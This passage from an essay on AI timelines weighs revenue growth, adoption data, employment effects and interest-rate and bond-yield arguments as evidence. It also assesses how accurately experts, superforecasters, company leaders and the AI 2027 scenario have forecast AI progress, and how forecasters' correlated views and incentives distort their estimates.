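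| Employment and growth | Little change at first, then a very large one | Little change, or a slow one | Follows deployment |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise early, according to the standard theory | Stay near their usual level | Should come before capability |

### Erdil's revenue forecast

In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil described a future in which a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year in ten years. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year.

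The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the second is annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold over the year, the company took in about $25 billion during those 12 months, because revenue in most of the earlier months was far lower than in the last. At that growth rate, the 12-month total would pass $30 billion about a month later. Revenue therefore reached Erdil's ten-year figure within three years on either measure.

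Other forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high.

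Erdil had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, as it usually does. About a year and a half after the dialogue, he said on an Epoch AI podcast that being wrong about revenue was probably the most informative news he had received. He considered revenue more objective than math scores and more relevant to the economy. He cut his median estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

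Erdil didn't cut it further because he saw much slower progress in skills he thought most jobs require, such as carrying out a plan and adapting it when circumstances change. His example was Claude playing a Pokémon game. Claude had seen many guides to the game and could have told a human player what to do, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Agents in 2026 are much better at long tasks, and customers are paying partly for them, so someone who shared Erdil's view in early 2025 has reason to revise it again.

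How much further revenue can grow matters more than the level it has reached. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. Starting from $100 billion in July 2026, the two companies' revenue would reach a tenth of world output, $10 trillion, in late 2030 if it tripled every year, in early 2033 if it doubled, and in late 2037 if it grew by half. A person with short timelines for economic transformation therefore has to expect revenue to keep growing very fast at a scale where no company has managed it.

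### Revenue as an anchor

For the revenue method in its August 2026 model, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters then guessed what that company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder, and extended the curve to that amount.

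If capability rises 15 points a year, the curve gives tenfold annual revenue growth, about what Anthropic had achieved for several years. The forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. Because the model links revenue to capability rather than to the date, it can account for slower data-centre construction or for AI that speeds up its own development.

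The next table starts from Anthropic's $65 billion and shows the waiting time for three possible targets. The targets are only illustrations.

| Revenue when the Automated Coder arrives | Revenue triples yearly | Grows sixfold | Grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 17 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| $1 trillion | 30 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| $3 trillion | 42 months | 26 months | 20 months |

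Nobody knows how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. It could build one while its revenue was still modest and use it privately, or it could earn trillions from AI that still needed human programmers.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's post raised the second possibility. One wrote that a laboratory can sell more use of its models without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders. Another thought much of the year's revenue came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Such revenue can rise without any improvement in capability. Competition can instead hold revenue down while models improve, because companies with equally good models may have to cut prices. The forecasters acknowledge that their curve also leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers.

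Revenue may also lag behind what the models can do. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra said she had been consistently wrong since 2020 about how well impressive lab abilities would turn into economic value. Kokotajlo thought she should conclude that making products takes time and tedious work, rather than that the systems lacked the ability. If he was right, some of today's revenue comes from customers learning to use abilities that are a year or two old, and revenue would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving.

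Revenue is good evidence that AI does work people will pay for, and strong evidence against the view that the models only do well on tests. It is weaker evidence about when AI will reach a particular milestone. Revenue also affects that date directly, because it pays for the chips that companies use to train the next models.

### Adoption and output

The number of businesses using AI has grown much more slowly than the money they spend on it. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, in answers to the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years, or in about three and a half years if it follows an S-shaped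 curve instead.

Revenue that grows fivefold a year nearly triples in eight months, while the number of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth over the same period. Consumers and foreign firms account for some of the difference, but existing customers must also be spending far more. The Census figure doesn't capture this because it counts a firm once, whether the firm uses AI for an occasional letter or for half its programming. Todd reports a measure closer to use, the share of work tasks done with AI's help. It was 5.7% at the end of 2025, and most forecasters had expected 4%.

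Even heavy use of AI may add little to a firm's final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this in software, and a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports their results. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

An example produces the same two percentages. Suppose a team writes 10 changes to its program each week and has enough reviewers to check 13. With AI, the team writes 28, an increase of 180%. The reviewers can still check only 13, so releases rise by 30% and the other 15 changes wait or go unused. More releases needn't bring more downloads, because users have limited time and may divide it among more programs.

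The example also shows why today's small gain is a poor guide to later gains. If AI then doubles the number of changes the team can review, releases jump from 13 a week to 26, even though AI has become no better at writing code. Someone with short timelines can accept all of Demirer's figures and expect AI to take over the reviewing next, while someone with long timelines expects another step, such as deciding what customers want, to hold the team back. If the rise in releases or downloads began to match the rise in code, that would be evidence for short timelines.

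### Jobs and economic growth

AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment so far. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected this. Customers' spending on AI is still small compared with the world economy, since $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output. Even if customers gained five times what they paid, the gain would be about 0.5% of world output, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth when spread over several years.

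How much this absence counts against short timelines depends on the event being forecast. Capability can come well before deployment, but an economy can hardly reach 30% annual growth without first passing through some unusual years. The table applies Bayes' rule to both events, using a starting probability of 20% for each and illustrative likelihoods.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of no large effect by late 2026 if the event is coming | If it isn't | New probability |
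|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most remote work | 90% | 97% | 19% |
| The world economy grows 30% a year | 50% | 97% | 11% |

The forecast for capability hardly changes, while the forecast for growth falls by almost half. Each further year without an effect will be stronger evidence, because the economy will have less time left to change.

Matthew Barnett, who debated Erdil on the Epoch AI podcast, forecast AI capabilities and economic growth separately. His median for AI with the abilities needed for 30% growth was 10 to 15 years away, or possibly less. His median for the growth itself was about 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70–80% sure that it would follow even if AI matched people at everything. If he were 75% sure, he would give explosive growth a 50% chance only once he was two-thirds sure that the abilities existed, even if growth followed immediately.

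AI may affect young workers' employment first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may have contributed to this gap, since it does many of the tasks firms used to give to beginners. But the gap may also reflect the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and cutbacks by technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Both changes hurt young programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI.

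Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be weak evidence about transformative AI, because a firm that hires fewer beginners may keep or even add experienced staff. The title of the 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The gap would be more informative if it spread to older workers and to occupations that had no hiring boom. If deployment timelines are short, this should happen within a few years. If the gap closes as technology hiring recovers, AI was probably not the main cause.

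### The interest-rate argument

Financial markets might give earlier evidence. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders.

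The simplest version uses the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later. A risk of extinction raises ρ. σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one period to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, consumption growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even with σ at 2, growth of 30% would give a rate of 16%.

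Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) accepts the first explanation and uses asset prices as evidence for the claim in its title.

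But interest rates could be far below 31% even if investors thought 30% growth was possible. Suppose they think it might begin in ten years and that otherwise growth will stay at 1%. A bond pays the same amount in both futures, but an extra dollar is worth very little to people who have become enormously rich, so investors value the bond almost entirely for what it pays in the ordinary future. The Ramsey assumptions then give these rates on a 30-year bond.

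| Chance that 30% growth begins in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI within a decade or so. But we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%, because a 20% chance adds only 0.7 percentage points to rates, and government borrowing or an ageing population could easily move rates that much.

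Chow and colleagues also tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so they didn't have to estimate investors' inflation expectations. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth. Forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries gave similar results. But these data include no growth rates near 30%, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond them.

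Chow and colleagues discuss several ways the relationship could fail. Uncertainty makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Suppose σ is 1 and expected growth rises from 1% to 3%, but the standard deviation of growth also rises to 20 percentage points. The precautionary effect cancels the two-point rise in the interest rate that higher growth would cause, so the rate stays at 2%. New goods could also keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" is not one thing.

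Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth could raise company profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless. AI companies' shares may also rise simply because investors expect those companies to make money.

### Bond yields around model releases

A more direct test is how bonds respond to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields (the interest rates bonds pay at their current price) moved around major model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if a release makes investors expect transformative AI sooner. Instead they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for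 some long bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Many other events move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi chose random dates 5,000 times, matching the number of real releases in each year, and checked how often these produced changes as large. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, such changes were rare, with a p-value of about 4% after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time, gave a p-value of 8%. With windows of 30 trading days, the p-values were 13% and 15%, too high to rule out chance with much confidence.

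They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier or later afterwards. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the forecast moved earlier. That makes coincidence less likely, but it also makes the fall more puzzling, because good news about AI progress came with lower interest rates.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither explanation seems likely for so many releases. If the effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 percentage points.

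In other models, yields can fall while growth speeds up. In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this kind of model, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) used a different model, in which expecting transformative AI pushes rates up well before the AI arrives.

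*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, based on the government's finances. If AI raises growth, the United States will collect more tax and repay its debt more easily. That would make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. The type of release may also matter. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise around releases of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and fall around releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves.

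The bond study is some evidence that investors take large effects from AI seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss low interest rates by saying that bond traders never think about AI. But the study measures changes in investors' beliefs around each release, and economists disagree about whether a lower yield means that investors expect more growth or less. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle this, so a forecaster has no sound basis for moving a date earlier or later because yields fell.

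## Other people's forecasts and how accurate they have been

Most people take their date for transformative AI from someone they trust rather than working it out from benchmark trends or bond yields, so it matters how accurate that person's earlier forecasts were. Nobody has a track record of forecasting transformative AI itself, but several groups have made forecasts about AI progress that can now be scored.

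### Contests and tournaments

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran an early contest through the forecasting site Hypermind, with prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the following four years. One was MATH, a test of competition mathematics made by his research group, on which the best score in August 2021 was 6.9%. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the best model scored about 68%. On a benchmark of how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them, progress was somewhat slower than they expected.

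These forecasters were not unusually cautious. Steinhardt had been surprised that they predicted a score over 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond any model. He also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best score in 2026. AI's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

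However, the size of the error depends partly on the date the forecasts came due. A single model, Minerva, raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, and its makers published the result that day. If the forecasts had come due a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Four of the questions that have since been settled were about AI benchmarks and competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

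| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected the gold medal years later than it came. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who got that right would have done well on every row. Counted as one result, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the last column gives 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four results were independent.

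Across the 38 settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

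Forecasts of benchmark scores have since improved. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The tournament's forecasts were for 2024, which hadn't happened yet, so he compared them with newer ones from Metaculus. The ranks of the experts and superforecasters therefore reflect agreement with Metaculus as well as accuracy.

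Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered AI Digest's survey about the coming year. Most were junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% against 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). Their largest errors were on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, about half the true figure, and their forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was three times the actual share. Cotra came third, but her next round of forecasts looked too conservative within weeks.

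### The LEAP panel and Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has been less accurate. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presented these forecasts after GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' 2026 forecast was too low even at the bottom of that range, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

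In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open. A rise from 1.5 hours to the experts' 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. This matches METR's long-run rate, although several newer estimates were near four months.

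Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, describes the same mistake in his own early forecasts. He often settled halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He predicted 6 hours for the time horizon, which seemed on track in October.

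In his October 2026 comparison, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. But experts don't always expect faster progress than superforecasters. When LEAP asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability, superforecasters gave a median of 2028 and experts gave 2030.

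The researchers' largest error may be in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that a model had solved one. Todd warns that mathematicians haven't yet validated the result and may need several years to do so. Until they do, it is too early to say the forecast was off by 28 years. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

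### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd finds that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He thinks someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, about 22 months away. Allowing up to three times as long, as Todd's rule does, gives a range from early 2027 to autumn 2030, which leaves the date very uncertain. The rule also comes from promises about the near future, and forecasts of larger changes may slip by more.

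The scenario *AI 2027* can be checked in more detail because it gave numbers and events for each part of the period. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, since its writers estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. They should have expected some delay, because the scenario's dates were earlier than their own median estimates.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists failed predictions. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China has merged its AI projects and given them priority for computing power, and the leading American company has secured itself against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. The forecasters saw no sign of the merger, and doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic was secure even against current AI agents. Their largest numerical error was expecting far more public concern about AI than surveys show, though they wonder whether they chose a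 poor measure.

The people who wrote the scenario also graded it. They chose the measures and the method of averaging, and they left some older predictions out of the latest evaluation. Outsiders can check the individual predictions, but the single figure for pace depends on these choices. The scenario's boldest claims, about AI taking over AI research, concern 2027 and can't be graded yet.

### From short questions to distant dates

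Knowing who forecast benchmark scores well is little help in deciding whose long-range date to believe. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagreed in this way. If Erdil thinks benchmarks miss most of what a job requires, a correct forecast of FrontierMath supports his view as much as Lifland's. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no correlation between accuracy in its 2022 tournament and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

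Superforecasters earned their reputation on events much closer in time. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The year 2045 is more than 20 times further away than that 300-day horizon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such distant questions, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration on AGI.

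Luck is also hard to rule out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next presidential election is a coin toss but wants to top a leaderboard. The best strategy is to pick a winner and answer every question about 2025 as if that candidate will win, which has an even chance of beating every honest forecaster and otherwise fails completely. The same thing can happen with AI forecasts even when nobody is trying to game a contest. Anyone who has assumed fast progress in every answer since 2021 now has an excellent record, but it rests largely on one correct bet, and an equally skilled forecaster who assumed slow progress has a terrible record.

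Earlier generations mostly made the opposite mistake and expected AI too soon. *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found that forecasters most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions. One of those failed predictions was Hans Moravec's date of 2010. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that, overall, the researchers had been about right. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The claim that everyone underestimates AI therefore fits benchmarks and revenue in the 2020s much better than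 other measures or earlier decades.

Recent forecasting errors are a good reason to doubt experts who expect slow progress on next year's tests, but a weaker reason to move their date for AGI. LEAP's median expert gives 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century, which was about 24 years away at the time of the survey. Correcting that date by the size of recent errors gives very different results depending on the error used. The panel's time-horizon forecast implied a doubling time 1.8 times too long, and dividing 24 years by 1.8 gives late 2039. Todd expected FrontierMath to take about five times as long as it did to get close to the maximum, and dividing by five gives early 2031. There is no evidence in the record for preferring one correction over the other, or for applying any benchmark correction to AGI.

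### Five forecasts from one source

Averaging many forecasts often helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people's errors cancelled out others'. Errors don't cancel out when people copy each other's forecasts, because the copies have the same errors.

Suppose five commentators all say that AGI will probably arrive before 2040. A listener starts at even odds, and she thinks someone who has studied the evidence is twice as likely to say this if AGI does arrive by then as if it doesn't. If the five studied the evidence separately, she should multiply her odds by 2 five times, or by 32 in total, which takes her to 97%. If they all took the date from one report, she should multiply by 2 only once, which takes her to 67%.

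Opinions can also converge when people think for themselves. Suppose the five start at even odds, speak in turn, and each have one piece of private evidence that either doubles or halves the odds of arrival before 2040. The first two have evidence for arrival before 2040, and both say "before 2040". The third has evidence against it, but their combined evidence outweighs hers, so she also says "before 2040". She would have said the same whatever her evidence was, so the fourth and fifth learn nothing from her and follow the first two as well. Economists call this an information cascade.

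| How the five came to agree | Factor | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each studied the evidence separately | 32 | 97% |
| The first two did, and the others followed | 4 | 80% |
| All five repeated one report | 2 | 67% |

The cascade can hide the fact that most commentators' own evidence points the other way. If the last three commentators all had evidence against arrival before 2040, combining all five commentators' evidence would put the probability of arrival by then at 33%, even though all five had publicly said it was likely.

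Forecasters influence one another. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". That was a sensible use of evidence, but the tournament's record is therefore not independent of the contest's. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* found that only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. New AI models may have persuaded each of them separately, or some may have followed the others, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models all show it. But people who answer surveys and bet in markets can read the computing-power models, so the three sources aren't independent.

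Asking an AI system for a date doesn't avoid the problem. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to less traditional questions. A chatbot may also have learned from many published timelines, so its answer could just repeat them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* warns that an AI can earn decent scores on a forecasting benchmark by following prediction-market prices, so those scores don't measure its own ability. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but its point applies equally to people who repeat the Metaculus median.

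### Pressures on forecasters

Company leaders compete for investors, which gives them a reason to name early dates. A reader of Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* called them "outrageously motivated" and asked why anyone should trust them more than tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. Their dates can still be right, and Todd's comparison suggests that they were less wrong than most, but the motive makes their statements weak evidence on their own. If a chief executive would predict AGI within three years 95% of the time when it is coming and 80% of the time when it isn't, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

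People who work on AI safety face other pressures, because early dates make their work look more urgent and help them raise money and recruit. Cotra's friends criticised her only for moving too slowly towards early dates, and Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast partly to argue for a pause. Kokotajlo and Lifland weakened their own case for urgency when they moved their dates later during 2025, so that revision is harder to explain as advocacy.

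Sceptics have reputations to protect too. Gary Marcus is well known for criticising claims about AI, so admitting that one of them was right would hurt his reputation more than it would hurt an unknown professor's. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make great progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd now counts Schmidt among the few who saw the progress of 2026 coming. An academic who has spent years on a rival approach to AI also has a reason to expect present methods to fail.

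Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But insiders know things that outsiders don't. One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did and stayed out of the MMLU question, so the crowd's forecast lacked its best-informed participant. A listener who can't find one person with both independence and inside knowledge can consult an insider and an outsider, and ask each for reasons that would still hold if someone with the opposite motive gave them.

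### Borrowing a number openly

Forecasters sometimes distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe based only on the evidence and arguments she has assessed herself. An all-things-considered view also takes other people's conclusions into account, and is the one to use for decisions. Someone who has spent an afternoon on the subject should usually give those conclusions heavy weight in her all-things-considered view.

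Forecasters can mislead others by publishing only the forecast they reach after adjusting for other people's views. Suppose one forecaster, going by her own reading of the evidence, puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20%, and another puts it at 60%. They respect each other, so both move to 40% and publish that. A third person sees two experts agree and becomes confident in 40%, although the two had drawn very different conclusions from the evidence. If they had published 20% and 60%, the third person could still have averaged the figures and would also have known to ask why they differed.

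Kokotajlo's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* depends on how fast AI's help to programmers is growing. His reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he used five months. He explained that he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression was that growth was slower. In the simplest version of the model, this change moves the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from November 2027 to May 2028. A reader who has already counted Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions can subtract those six months to avoid counting them twice.

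A quoted forecast should also include its definition and conditions. LEAP's 2050 date is for AGI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of that person's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and the median without that condition falls in the late 2050s.

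The same adjustment turns the panel's 25% by 2039 into 20%. Suppose a person's own estimate for the same event by 2039 is 40%, and she trusts the panel as much as herself. She can say, "I'd act on 30%. My own estimate is 40%, and I've averaged it with about 20% from the experts LEAP surveyed in spring 2026." Someone who already relies on LEAP then knows that only the 40% is new and can ask her reasons for it.
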